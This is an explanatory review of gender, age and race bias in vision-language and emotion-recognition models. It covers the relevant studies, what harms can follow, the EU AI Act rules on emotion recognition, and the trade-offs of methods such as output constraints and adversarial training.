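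LLaVA labelled 84% of the original happy faces in RAF-DB as happy, but only 53% of those generated from descriptions. This is one of the largest changes in the table, and it affects both genders. Either the descriptions failed to convey the happiness or the generator failed to draw it in a way LLaVA recognised. A developer who trained an emotion recogniser on these pictures with the original labels would give it many doubtful examples of happiness, nearly all of them pictures of women.

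### What the heatmaps can explain

To look for a cause of the drift, Dogan and colleagues examined which parts of a picture LLaVA relied on. They used Grad-CAM, which calculates how strongly small changes in the image features would affect the score of a chosen word, such as "happy", and displays the result as a heatmap over the picture. They averaged the heat within the hair, face, body and background, then divided each average by the sum of the averages so that the shares added up to 1. The RAF-DB pictures have no body region because they are close-ups.

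Since each region's heat is an average, a large background doesn't get a larger share just because of its size. A uniform heatmap would give every region the same share, which is 25% with four regions and 33.3% with three.

| Region | Happy, PHASE | Angry, PHASE | Sports, PHASE | Caring, PHASE | Happy, RAF-DB | Angry, RAF-DB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair | 22.4% | 23.4% | 23.1% | 23.1% | 30.6% | 30.4% |
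| Face | 23.1% | 23.8% | 22.7% | 23.9% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| Body | 27.0% | 27.7% | 27.3% | 28.0% | – | – |
| Background | 27.6% | 25.1% | 26.9% | 25.0% | 37.4% | 35.4% |
| Uniform heatmap | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

Hair receives less than its uniform share of the heat in every column, and no region differs from its uniform share by more than about 4 points. The paper still treats the share for hair as a concern, because hair reveals little about emotion but often correlates with gender. Individual pictures vary much more, with standard deviations of 9 to 23 points, and the paper shows examples where the heat is mainly on the hair or background. On average, LLaVA's heatmaps weren't focused on the face, which is a reasonable concern for emotion recognition, but the averages don't show that the model relied on hair.

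Even a strong focus on hair wouldn't explain the drift. The heatmaps relate to LLaVA's choice of an emotion or activity label, but the image generator set the new person's gender, usually from a description that didn't mention it. The paper also doesn't report separate averages for men and women, which might have shown whether LLaVA used hair differently for each. A researcher could look for the cause of the drift by adding the original person's gender and age to the descriptions and measuring how much of the drift disappeared.

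### What happens over many exchanges

The large experiments used only one exchange per photograph. In a smaller test, Dogan and colleagues started from short prompts such as "a person feeling happy" and ran five rounds for each of the seven emotions. The pictures mostly showed young, light-skinned women, although some of the sad ones were silhouettes whose gender or age was hard to judge. There were too few pictures to draw statistical conclusions.

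The researchers justified using a single exchange by showing that successive descriptions and pictures were very similar. The cosine similarity between one description and the next was typically above 0.8. But descriptions that call everyone a "person" can stay almost identical while the people in the pictures change, so this doesn't show that the demographic mix had settled.

The rates at which pictures changed gender suggest that it might not have. Suppose that in every round a share $a$ of the men became women and a share $b$ of the women became men. Women's share would stop changing when the two flows were equal, at

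$$w^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

After the first exchange, women made up 66% of the people in dance and music, 77% in happy scenes and 20% in sports. If the rates from that exchange stayed the same, these shares would eventually reach about 80%, 83% and 27%. These predictions are rough, because later rounds would start from generated pictures and might have different rates.

Longer experiments with other subjects also suggest that small steps can add up to a large change. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected LLaVA to an earlier generator, Stable Diffusion XL. They ran 700 sequences of 100 rounds, using 100 starting prompts and seven settings for the randomness of LLaVA's descriptions. After about 20 rounds, the average cosine distance from one step to the next had settled at 0.13 to 0.22 (a similarity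 of 0.78 to 0.87). Yet the sequences ended at a distance of about 0.85 from their starting prompts.

The final descriptions fell into 12 groups, including lighthouses, cathedrals and luxurious rooms. One sequence began with a prime minister studying strategy documents, moved on to people reading in a library, and ended with an ornate red room. Hintze and colleagues didn't measure gender, age or race, and in sequences like this one the people eventually disappeared. Dogan and colleagues' instructions kept the exchange focused on a person, but Hintze and colleagues' instructions didn't, so people might continue to appear for longer in other systems.

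Hintze and colleagues then tried every combination of four image generators and four describing models. The choice of describer accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the content changed at each step, and the choice of generator for 0.2%. This fits the idea that the main losses occur when a model describes a picture in a short text. The generator could still matter for demographic drift, because a change from a man to a woman barely affects the measure if the descriptions say "person" both times.

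Repeated exchanges can also test which concepts a system links most strongly. *Saying the Unsaid* (2025) treats them as a telephone game, in which strongly linked concepts stay together and others drop out. In one sequence with GPT-4o's image generator, the pictures settled on a dog in a frame, which the study interprets as evidence that the system links dogs more strongly with frames than with televisions. A researcher could use the same procedure to test whether a man who is dancing is still shown as a man after repeated exchanges, and whether this lasts for more exchanges when he is boxing.

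In all of these experiments, each description is based only on the latest picture, so the system can't check the original for details that have been lost. In *The Image Reconstruction Game* (2026), the describer receives both the original picture and the latest attempt at every turn, and sends the generator corrections for up to ten turns. It could correct a picture in which a man in his sixties had become a young woman, but only if it mentioned age and gender, which LLaVA's descriptions rarely did.

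## What is known about age and race?

Most experiments on stereotyped associations compare women with men, even though age drifted more consistently than gender when models exchanged pictures and descriptions. Age is harder to study because it has no natural categories. Researchers have to decide where "old" begins, often without useful age labels. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) covers 92 collections of face images, only 26% of which include any information about age. Some of those only distinguish "young" from "old", and others use much wider age ranges for older people than for younger ones.

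Estimating age from appearance introduces errors. Wei and colleagues checked the FairFace classifier on 4,000 faces for each expression, generated from prompts that specified gender, race and age. FairFace almost always agreed with the prompts about gender, but it sometimes classified middle-aged faces as old. The generators may also have drawn some people older than requested.

Ageing also changes the face. A crease between the eyebrows can look like part of a frown, and weaker facial muscles can make a real expression fainter. A model could therefore misread older faces without having learned to link old age with any emotion.

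Combinations of age with race or gender are even harder to study because there are so few pictures. According to *A Feature-level Bias Evaluation Framework for Facial Expression Recognition Models* (2025), RAF-DB has fewer than 20 pictures of people aged 70 or over showing fear, and fewer than 20 showing anger. Even with 20 such pictures for testing, a measured recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

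### What happens with older faces

In *Age Bias in Emotion Detection*, Kim, Bryant and colleagues tested four commercial systems (Amazon Rekognition, Face++, Microsoft Face and Sighthound) in 2019 and again in 2020. They used FACES, a set of photographs of 171 adults in three age groups, each showing five emotions and a neutral expression. All four systems were most accurate for adults aged 19 to 31 and least accurate for those aged 69 to 80, and none exceeded 68% for the oldest group. Human judges had identified the expressions with at least 95% accuracy. Differences between women and men didn't explain the gap in accuracy between age groups.

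In *Female, white, 27?*, Pahl, Rieger and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in two other algorithms, which performed best for people under 34 and much worse for older people. Age affected performance more than ethnicity or gender did.

Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025) examined whether the mistakes favour a particular emotion, which lower accuracy alone doesn't show. In *Bridging the gap in FER*, they trained three networks on AffectNet and looked at which expressions the networks confused in laboratory photographs. The table gives F1 scores averaged over every expression except surprise, which was missing from the pictures of older people.

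| Network | Under 18 | 18 to 59 | 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 77.8 | 83.1 | 73.3 |
| Swin Transformer | 74.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 78.1 | 84.5 | 75.3 |

Scores for older people were 7 to 10 points lower than for other adults, but the difference varied by emotion. The networks recognised happiness, anger and disgust about as well at every age, and they recognised fear better in older people. Their main mistake with older people was to label neutral faces "sad" or "angry", and they also labelled many sad faces "disgusted". They often labelled children's sad or angry faces "neutral".

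These networks therefore do tend to mistake older people's neutral faces for sad or angry ones. This matches the stereotype of the grumpy old man, but Gaya-Morey and colleagues suggest that wrinkles are the cause. Their heatmaps show that the networks relied on similar regions (the forehead, eyes and corners of the mouth) to recognise sadness, anger and neutral faces. Nobody tested the wrinkle explanation directly by editing out the wrinkles to see whether the labels changed. Weaker muscles are a less likely cause of this mistake, because they should make sad faces look neutral, not the reverse. Scarce training data probably contributes too, since the mistake became less common when the researchers gave more weight to rare combinations of age and expression.

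All the older faces came from one collection, FACES, while the younger adults' faces came from five, so some of the difference between age groups could be due to the collections. But Kim and colleagues used FACES for every age group and still found the lowest accuracy for older people. The loss of accuracy is therefore well supported, but the evidence for the tendency towards sadness and anger comes from 114 older faces per expression, all from a single collection.

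### Imagining an older viewer

A model can also link age with the feelings of someone looking at a picture. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Ridoy, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 17 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro. It used 900 photographs that 822 people aged 18 to 74 had already rated, some for pleasantness and others for how activated the picture made them feel. Each model rated every photograph four times on the same seven-point scales, once with no age in the prompt and once each when told to imagine being 18 to 29, 30 to 59, and 60 or over. Of the 61,200 requests, 99.6% produced usable ratings.

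The experiment changes the age of the imagined viewer. It doesn't test how models perceive older people in pictures, and most of the photographs show scenes, objects or animals.

Without an age in the prompt, the models' pleasantness ratings followed the human averages closely, with a median correlation of 0.89. When prompted to imagine an older viewer instead of a young one, 16 of the 17 models gave lower ratings on average, by up to 0.23 points. Real older raters gave ratings 0.11 points higher than young raters did, though that difference could be due to chance.

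About half of the models' average drop in ratings for the older viewer came from 54 photographs, 6% of the collection. The collection flags these photographs as sensitive, but people rated them as pleasant. Most show nudity or erotic scenes. The models lowered their ratings of these photographs by an average of 0.85 points for the older viewer, while real older raters rated them 0.44 points higher than young raters did. The size of this human difference is uncertain (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.86) because only 25 of the people who rated pleasantness were 60 or over.

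The models were also poor at predicting which pictures young and old people would rate differently. Among people, these age differences depended heavily on how pleasant a picture was, so a model could appear to predict them just by recognising pleasant pictures. After Ridoy and colleagues removed this effect, the models' age differences correlated with the human ones at between −0.03 and 0.09. Because the human data are noisy, even a perfect model could reach only about 0.60. The models' age differences correlated much more strongly with one another, at 0.43 on average, so the models seem to share a pattern of age differences that these human ratings don't support.

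For the older viewer, the share of the models' descriptions that mentioned memories rose from 4% to 32%, and the share that used words about vulnerability rose from 11% to 21%. Mentions of excitement fell from 16% to 6%. The models also chose "sadness" and "fear" more often. Describing the viewer as retired, without giving an age, shifted the ratings in a similar way. This looks like a stereotype, but the prompts had told the models to take on an older person's perspective, so the experiment can't show whether they would do the same for a user they knew to be 70 without being told to.

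### Younger women and older men

Age and gender are linked in the pictures that models learn from. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia, IMDb, Flickr and YouTube. In every source, women were younger than men on average. The gap also appears where true ages are known, so it isn't only a product of how old people look. Female celebrities in pictures from IMDb were on average 6.5 years younger than male ones. In UTKFace, a dataset that developers use to train face models, the gap was 5.1 years by automatic estimates.

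US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men at work. The census has no figures on age by gender for individual occupations, so Guilbeault and colleagues compared whole industries. In production and in services, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google Images showed men as older. The celebrity figures are weaker evidence of distortion, since the entertainment industry may actually favour younger women.

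Language models also link men with older age. In GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, the social roles most associated with men were also those most associated with older people (a correlation of 0.87). When Guilbeault and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o mini, to write résumés for named applicants, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than men applying for the same jobs and had 0.9 years less experience.

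They also ran a Google search experiment with 459 people. Participants who found a picture of a woman in an occupation estimated the average age of people in it to be 1.75 years lower than a control group did, while those who found a picture of a man estimated it to be 0.64 years higher. But participants chose which pictures to use, so some may have picked a woman because they already thought of the occupation as young.

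This overlap complicates the findings on gender and emotion. If the women in a dataset are younger than the men, and younger people smile more in photographs, age could explain part of the link between women and happiness. A comparison of women with men can separate the effects of gender and age only if it holds age constant.

### Race and anger

In the best-known study on race, *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Rhue (2018) ran photographs of professional basketball players through two commercial services. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but the difference disappeared as their smiles widened. According to The Conversation's *Emotion-reading tech fails the racial bias test*, on average, Black players' anger scores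 from Face++ were twice as high as white players', and their contempt scores from Microsoft were three times as high.

Microsoft's result resembles the one for unclear pictures of cooks, where the association had the most influence when the picture gave little evidence. The Face++ result is more troubling because a clear smile didn't remove the difference. But players with equal smiles could have differed in other ways, such as how far they lowered their brows. The sample also provides no evidence about women or older people.

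Khan and Stinson (2025), in *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias*, tested two open models, one trained on AffectNet and the other on RAF-DB, on the FairFace photographs, which are labelled by observed race in seven categories. They examined 2,650 of the results. For faces that the models had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust), they recorded whether the person was in fact smiling or had a neutral expression. The last column below covers the remaining faces, which were neither smiling nor neutral.

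| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 43.9% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 27.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 20.7% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 16.6% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 15.8% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 10.9% |

At most 16% of the negative labels on Black faces could have been right, compared with 44% on white faces. Khan and Stinson describe this as a higher error rate, but the figures don't establish that the models misread a smile more often on a Black face. By Bayes' rule, for group $g$,

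$$P(\text{smiling} \mid \text{negative}, g) = \frac{P(\text{negative} \mid \text{smiling}, g)\,P(\text{smiling} \mid g)}{P(\text{negative} \mid g)}$$

The table shows what share of negative labels went to smiling faces, but the question is how often smiling faces get a negative label. Suppose a model gives a negative label to 5% of smiling faces and 50% of other faces, whatever the person's race. In a group of 1,000 people of whom 600 are smiling, 30 of the 230 negative labels (13%) would be on smiling faces. If 800 were smiling, 40 of the 140 negative labels (29%) would be. The gap in the table could therefore come partly from differences in how often each group smiles in FairFace. Khan and Stinson examined similar numbers of faces for each combination of race and predicted emotion, so their sample can't be used to work out the missing rates. The study points in the same direction as Rhue's,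 but it tested different systems and measured something else.

The mix of races in the training data seems to explain only part of such differences. In *Addressing Racial Bias in Facial Emotion Recognition* (2023), researchers varied one race's share of the training pictures while keeping the others equal. This had some effect on how well models recognised emotions in each race, but the researchers concluded that balancing the races in the data can't by itself correct biased annotations.

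The Psychologist describes an experiment in which 152 American parents judged the expressions of 40 children, none of whom looked angry. The parents wrongly chose "angry" more often for Black children, and the combination of a child's race and perceived age also predicted this error. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) found a similar link in text. A popular emotion model wrongly detected anger in 60% of the tweets in African American English that weren't angry, compared with 25% of such tweets in General American English.

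### Changing one feature at a time

To separate the effects of race, age and gender, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, used 18,000 artificial faces. They came from 100 starting faces, each with a version for every combination of two genders and three races (Asian, Black and white). Each version then varied separately in age, smile, lighting and pose. The researchers measured how well each face matched words for traits such as friendliness and competence in CLIP. Leaving aside small variations in wording, the score for face $i$ and trait $d$ is

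$$\Delta\cos(i,d) = \cos(i, \text{"a } d \text{ person"}) - \cos(i, \text{"a person"})$$

Subtracting the neutral phrase matters because CLIP matched some groups better than others even with "a person".

Changing the smile altered CLIP's scores more than changing age did, and changing the lighting altered them about as much as changing age. In a comparison of ordinary photographs, a difference in smiling could therefore look like a difference in how CLIP treats two groups.

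Black women had the lowest competence scores of any group when frowning and the highest when smiling broadly. Competence scores fell with age for white women and more steeply for Black women, but stayed roughly constant for men, differences that an analysis of age alone would have averaged together.

The age pattern for Black women didn't appear in two collections of real photographs. Hausladen and colleagues argue that uncontrolled differences in expression, lighting and pose hid it. The pattern could also be a quirk of the artificial faces, although human annotators checked the edits. The faces that varied in age all had the same expression, so the study can't show whether a smile affects older and younger women's scores differently. It also measures character traits in one version of CLIP, which is only indirect evidence about emotion labels.

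Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) ran the closest controlled test for activities, reported in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*. They gave four models photographs of 40 real people, ten each of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, all with neutral expressions and the same background and lighting. The models wrote 50 short stories about each person's typical day.

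All four models that Lee and colleagues tested mentioned basketball more often for Black people, although the pictures showed only faces. This link is more convincing than other links between race and topics, such as art or health care, which varied from model to model. The models also wrote more similar stories about women than about men, and the more typically male or female a face looked, the more similar the stories were. The study didn't vary age, and it used ten faces per group, so a few unusual faces could have affected the results.

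## What harm can follow, and what do laws cover?

When a model writes basketball into a story about a Black person's day, it reproduces a narrow idea of what Black people do. This is representational harm, in which a system depicts a group in a demeaning or narrowing way. Allocative harm, which the story itself does not cause, occurs when a system withholds something from people, such as a job, care or a service. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019) credits the distinction to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. Kate Crawford, a Microsoft researcher, presented it that year in a keynote called "The Trouble with Bias", which Gizmodo reported. According to *Bias I*, an online summary, Crawford described allocative harms as immediate and easy to quantify, and representational harms as long-term, diffuse and hard to formalise.

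### From a neutral face to a security check

Suppose a railway station uses cameras to detect angry people, and a man with a neutral expression walks past. The model was trained on pictures like those in AffectNet, so it labels a man's face angry on less evidence than a woman's. It labels him angry, the system alerts a guard, and the guard stops him, so he misses his train. The wrong label becomes an allocative harm only when the guard acts on it.

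The model from case A of the 400 faces shows how large the effect could be. It labelled 25% of non-angry men and 5% of non-angry women as angry, and it recognised anger in 95% of angry men and 75% of angry women. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women pass the camera, and 2% of each group are angry.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Truly angry | 20 | 20 |
| Angry and flagged | 19 | 15 |
| Not angry but flagged | 245 | 49 |
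| All flagged | 264 | 64 |
| Overall accuracy | 75.4% | 94.6% |

In the original test, half of each group was angry and the two kinds of error cancelled out. At the station, hardly anyone is angry, so nearly all the errors are false "angry" labels, most of them for men. If $p$ is the share of each group that is angry, the accuracy gap is

$$\text{women's accuracy} - \text{men's accuracy} = 0.2\,(1-2p)$$

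The gap is zero in a balanced test and 19 percentage points at the station. This threshold flags 16% of passengers, so a real operator would probably set a stricter one. That would reduce false alarms but not necessarily make them more equal.

There is much better evidence for the early steps than for the last one. Rhue tested commercial services on photographs of basketball players, and Kim and colleagues tested them on a research collection. Neither study followed what customers did with the results. Dogan and colleagues name wellbeing assessment and safety monitoring as sensitive uses, but they also tested models on dataset pictures. These studies can't show how often a wrong label leads a guard to stop someone or an employer to reject an applicant.

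### Care work in an image search

Suppose a designer making a leaflet for a care home searches for pictures of a "caregiver", using a search engine that ranks images with a model like CLIP. Konavoor and colleagues found that "caregiver" was one of the phrases closest to women's faces, so pictures of women could rank above equally suitable pictures of men. The designer chooses from the first few results, and the leaflet shows only women. A man considering care work sees nobody like himself in it. If the leaflet goes online, it can end up in the training data of a later model.

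If a captioning model describes a blurred figure helping an elderly patient as "a woman", a blind reader who relies on the caption can't tell that the model guessed.

In the search example, the harm comes from the pattern across many pictures, even though every picture may be accurate and the search engine hasn't refused anyone anything. The size of the harm depends on whether pictures change what people believe.

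### Do stereotyped pictures change beliefs?

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) tested this in a preregistered experiment, reported in *Online images amplify gender bias*. They recruited a nationally representative sample of 450 people in the US, 423 of whom completed the task. Participants in one group each looked up 22 occupations, from a list of 54 in science, technology and the arts, and uploaded pictures of them from Google Images. A second group did the same with text from Google News. A control group looked up unrelated things, such as apples and guitars. Participants rated the gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 for women to 1 for men.

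The researchers measured the strength of each association as its distance from zero. It was 0.06 higher in the image group than in either of the other two groups, which barely differed from each other. Some occupations shifted much more. The average rating for "model", for example, was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the image group.

Part of the reason is that pictures usually show a person's gender, while text can leave it out. But pictures also had a stronger effect when both showed gender. The average strength was 0.41 for participants who uploaded a gendered picture and 0.35 for those who uploaded a gendered text about the same occupations.

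Participants gave each rating soon after choosing a picture, so the ratings may partly reflect what they had just seen rather than a lasting belief. To look for longer effects, the researchers used an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair men with science and women with liberal arts. The image group scored 0.11 higher than the control group and still scored significantly higher three days later. It differed from the text group by 0.05, which could be due to chance (P = 0.09). Guilbeault and colleagues call these results only suggestive, partly because psychologists dispute the test's reliability.

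The experiment is good evidence that pictures can strengthen gender associations in the short term. The average effect was small, and one session can't show whether it grows over years of seeing similar pictures. Applying the result to AI systems requires some extrapolation, because participants saw search results about occupations, not AI-generated pictures or labels for activities and emotions.

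### Microsoft's withdrawal

In June 2022, Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that the company would retire the parts of its Face service that inferred emotion, gender and age, or detected smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using these features.

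Microsoft cited privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the difficulty of generalising the link between expressions and feelings across uses, regions and demographic groups. It also warned that customers could misuse the features, leading to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. Kim and colleagues had found the service less accurate for older adults, but Microsoft didn't base its decision on a measured accuracy gap.

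Microsoft only partly withdrew the features, keeping them for accessibility tools such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. The Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that Microsoft had retired emotion inference only in its Azure Face services. General vision-language models can still describe someone's mood when a user asks.

### What the EU AI Act bans

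Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. According to *Recital 44* of the Act, these systems may lead to discriminatory outcomes because their reliability is limited and because expressions vary between cultures, between situations and within one person. The imbalance of power at work and in education, according to the recital, adds to the danger.

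An unreliable system doesn't necessarily discriminate, since it could misread everyone equally often and in the same way. The experiments on men's anger and older people's neutral faces help connect unreliability to discrimination because they show errors that differ between groups.

The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, explain how the ban applies in particular cases:

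| Use | Position under the guidelines |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger | Prohibited |
| An employer uses emotion recognition in recruitment | Prohibited |
| A school monitors students' interest and attention | Prohibited |
| An employer monitors staff for burnout | Prohibited, despite the medical exception |
| An employer measures the anxiety of staff using dangerous machines | Allowed if strictly necessary for safety |
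| A call centre tracks its customers' anger | Not prohibited, but high-risk |
| A security system looks for angry faces in a crowd | Normally not prohibited, but high-risk |
| A system detects a driver's fatigue | Not emotion recognition |
| A broadcaster counts how often its presenters smile | Not emotion recognition |

Under the smile example, a stereotyped association could still affect people at work. The smile classifier that Denton and colleagues tested missed men's smiles about twice as often as women's. If an employer used such a system to reward staff who smiled more, men would be at a disadvantage, even if the system never inferred that anyone was happy. The Act's separate rules on AI for managing workers could still apply. Microsoft was stricter and withdrew smile detection along with emotion inference.

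The guidelines aren't binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, explains in *Prohibited practices*. The EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. It's unsettled whether the ban covers intentions, such as a worker's plan to steal. The European Commission thinks it does, but the Future of Privacy Forum interprets it more narrowly in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* because the ban's text mentions only emotions.

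### Duties on other uses, and the 2026 delay

Outside workplaces and education, organisations can generally use emotion recognition but must tell the people exposed to it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* states that this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The organisation doesn't have to explain what the system is for, so a shop could comply with a notice that emotion recognition is in use, without saying whether it wants to improve service or identify suspicious customers.

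The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Systems already on the market by then will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption doesn't apply to the ban, so an employer can't keep using a prohibited system that was already on the market.

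### Do the rules cover an association without an accuracy gap?

The ban on emotion recognition at work and in education applies whether or not anyone has measured a bias, so an employer can't avoid the ban by showing that a system is equally accurate for women and men.

For high-risk systems, whether the law covers an association depends on its effects. Developers must look for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. This wording doesn't require an accuracy gap, and the 2026 regulation lists bias and poor accuracy as separate risks. An association that led guards to stop more innocent men could therefore fall within the duty. But developers will find the association only if they choose a test that reveals it, and measuring overall accuracy on a balanced set of faces might not reveal it.

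The image search is harder to fit into these rules because it doesn't infer anyone's emotions and every user can see the same pictures. Someone would have to argue that a pattern in the pictures harms fundamental rights, without being able to point to a person who had lost a job or a service.

The 2026 regulation does make such patterns easier to study. It lets developers of other AI systems process sensitive data, such as people's race, to find and correct biases with the same kinds of effects, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the exchanges between models that Dogan and colleagues studied. Developers can do this only if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't work, and they must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. Under the regulation, this permission doesn't oblige anyone to look for bias.

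### Restrict these systems, or test them?

One argument for restricting emotion recognition is that a model can pass a test by copying the annotators' stereotypes. Testing also doesn't give workers or students more power to refuse monitoring, and even an accurate system could reveal feelings they would rather keep private.

One argument for permitting these systems with tests is that, without the camera, a guard would decide who looks angry, and Becker and colleagues found that people also link anger with men. A researcher can measure this link in a model by running it on thousands of photographs, which is impractical with every guard. But a widely sold model can repeat the same error at hundreds of stations, while a biased guard affects only one.

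Some uses also benefit the person who relies on the system. The guidelines allow emotion recognition that helps employees or students with autism, or that makes workplaces and schools more accessible to blind or deaf people. A mistake can still embarrass or confuse people, but it doesn't give an employer a reason to dismiss someone.

These arguments support the EU's ban on monitoring staff and students better than they would support a ban on every use. Testing is more promising for activities than for emotions, because activity labels are more reliable. A useful test of a system like the one at the station would need the mix of expressions found there and separate error rates for women and men. It would also need some record of how people felt, but passengers' own reports may be unreliable, because those whom a guard has just stopped have a reason to deny being angry.

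## What reduces the associations, and at what cost?

Developers who find a stereotyped association can correct the model's answers, change what the model learns, or edit its internal numbers. In experiments, each approach has lowered at least one measure of bias. The loss in accuracy ranges from almost nothing to nearly half, and some of the reductions in bias look smaller once you check what was measured.

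### Correcting the answers

Zhao and colleagues published a remedy for bias amplification together with the measure itself. They leave the trained model alone and adjust its predictions for a whole batch of pictures at once. Let $M$ and $W$ be the numbers of pictures in the batch that the model labels as a man or a woman doing some activity. The adjusted predictions should satisfy

$$b^* - \gamma \le \frac{M}{M+W} \le b^* + \gamma$$

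where $b^*$ is men's share in the training data and $\gamma$ is a margin, set at 0.05. For cooking, men's share should end up between 28% and 38%.

Each limit has a penalty $\lambda$ that starts at zero. The model labels every picture, and the method then updates the penalties. For the lower limit the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \lambda + \eta\left[(b^*-\gamma)(M+W) - M\right]\right)$$

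with a step size $\eta$ of 0.1. Suppose the model labels 100 pictures as cooking, 16 of them with men. The bracket is 28 − 16 = 12, so the penalty rises to 1.2. In the next round, the penalty adds $0.72\lambda$ to the score for "man cooking" and subtracts $0.28\lambda$ from the score for "woman cooking", so "man" gains exactly $\lambda$ on "woman". Pictures where the two scores were close switch to "man", while clear pictures of women keep their label. The rounds continue until every activity is within its limits, or for at most 100 rounds.

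On the imSitu test pictures, average amplification fell from 0.042 to 0.025, a 40.5% reduction, while accuracy barely changed (24.14% to 24.01%). For objects in MS-COCO, amplification fell from 0.040 to 0.021, again with almost no loss of accuracy. But 102 of the 212 verbs were still outside their margins, compared with 149 before, and men's share of the cooks rose only from 16% to 20%. The correction is the same for every picture, and Zhao and colleagues suspect this is why it worked poorly for verbs with little skew in the training data.

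Even if the method worked perfectly, it would only restore the skew of the training data, in which women outnumber men two to one among people cooking. It also relies on new pictures having the same mix of people as the training pictures. If it were given a batch of photographs from a restaurant where all the cooks are men, it would push the labels for some of those cooks towards "woman".

Jia and colleagues applied similar constraints to the model's probabilities. The number of violated constraints fell from 109 to 5, while accuracy fell only from 23.2% to 23.1%. Most of the amplification in the top answers remained, so this version mainly helps systems that use the probabilities directly.

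Wang and colleagues tested the 2017 constraints on MS-COCO using leakage, which measures how well gender can be guessed from a model's outputs. Amplification rose from 12.85 to 13.15 points, so the constraints didn't reduce it by this measure. They change how often "man" or "woman" accompanies each object, but presumably leave most of the gender information in the object scores. They also can't be applied to a system that doesn't predict gender.

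### Hiding gender from the model

Wang and colleagues' own remedy is adversarial training, which penalises a model for computing features that reveal gender. A second network, the critic $c$, predicts the person's gender $g_i$ from the features $h_i$ that the main network $p$ computes for picture $X_i$. The critic learns to minimise its error $L_c$. The main network learns to minimise

$$L_p = \sum_i \left[ L(p(X_i), Y_i) - \lambda\, L_c(c(h_i), g_i) \right]$$

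The first term is the error in recognising the activity $Y_i$. The second subtracts the critic's error, so the main network's loss falls as the critic's error rises. The developer uses $\lambda$ to set how much accuracy to give up for less gender information. Training the critic requires gender labels, but the finished system doesn't need them.

Wang and colleagues compared this with simply blacking people out. The results below are for imSitu.

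| Method | Gender guessed from predictions | Amplification in points | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.9% | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Faces blacked out | 75.7% | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| People blacked out with a rectangle | 63.1% | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial training | 62.7% | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial training on balanced data | 57.5% | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Adversarial training removed two-thirds of the amplification and lowered F1 by about two points. Covering people with a black rectangle removed half of the amplification but nearly halved F1, because the rectangle also hides the person's pose and whatever they are holding. Covering only the face had almost no effect.

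The amplification column exaggerates the difference between covering people and adversarial training. An attacker guessed gender about equally well after either one (63.1% and 62.7%, respectively). The model with people covered gets a worse amplification score mainly because it is less accurate and is therefore compared with noisier labels. The main advantage of adversarial training is that the model stays more accurate.

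Covering the background instead has a similar drawback. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) found that showing an action recognition model only the people in each video, with the background removed, made it rely less on scenery but sharply reduced its accuracy on ordinary videos.

Meister and colleagues examined what an adversary removes, using a variant of Wang and colleagues' method that visibly blacks out parts of the picture. On MS-COCO, 76.8% of the removed pixels came from the scene and 23.2% from people. The method most often obscured giraffes, trains, elephants, buses and horses, which are all objects the model is supposed to recognise. Meister and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to remove gender from these pictures without also removing information the task needs.

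The method favoured people somewhat, even though 76.8% of the pixels it removed were background. A person fills only 13% to 18% of the frame on average, so in a picture of one person, random removal would take more than 80% of its pixels from the background. This variant is the weakest of the adversarial versions on MS-COCO, where it lowered amplification from 9.9 to 8.0 points. The version that works on the network's last set of features lowered it to 4.6, but it produces no edited picture, so it is harder to tell what it discards.

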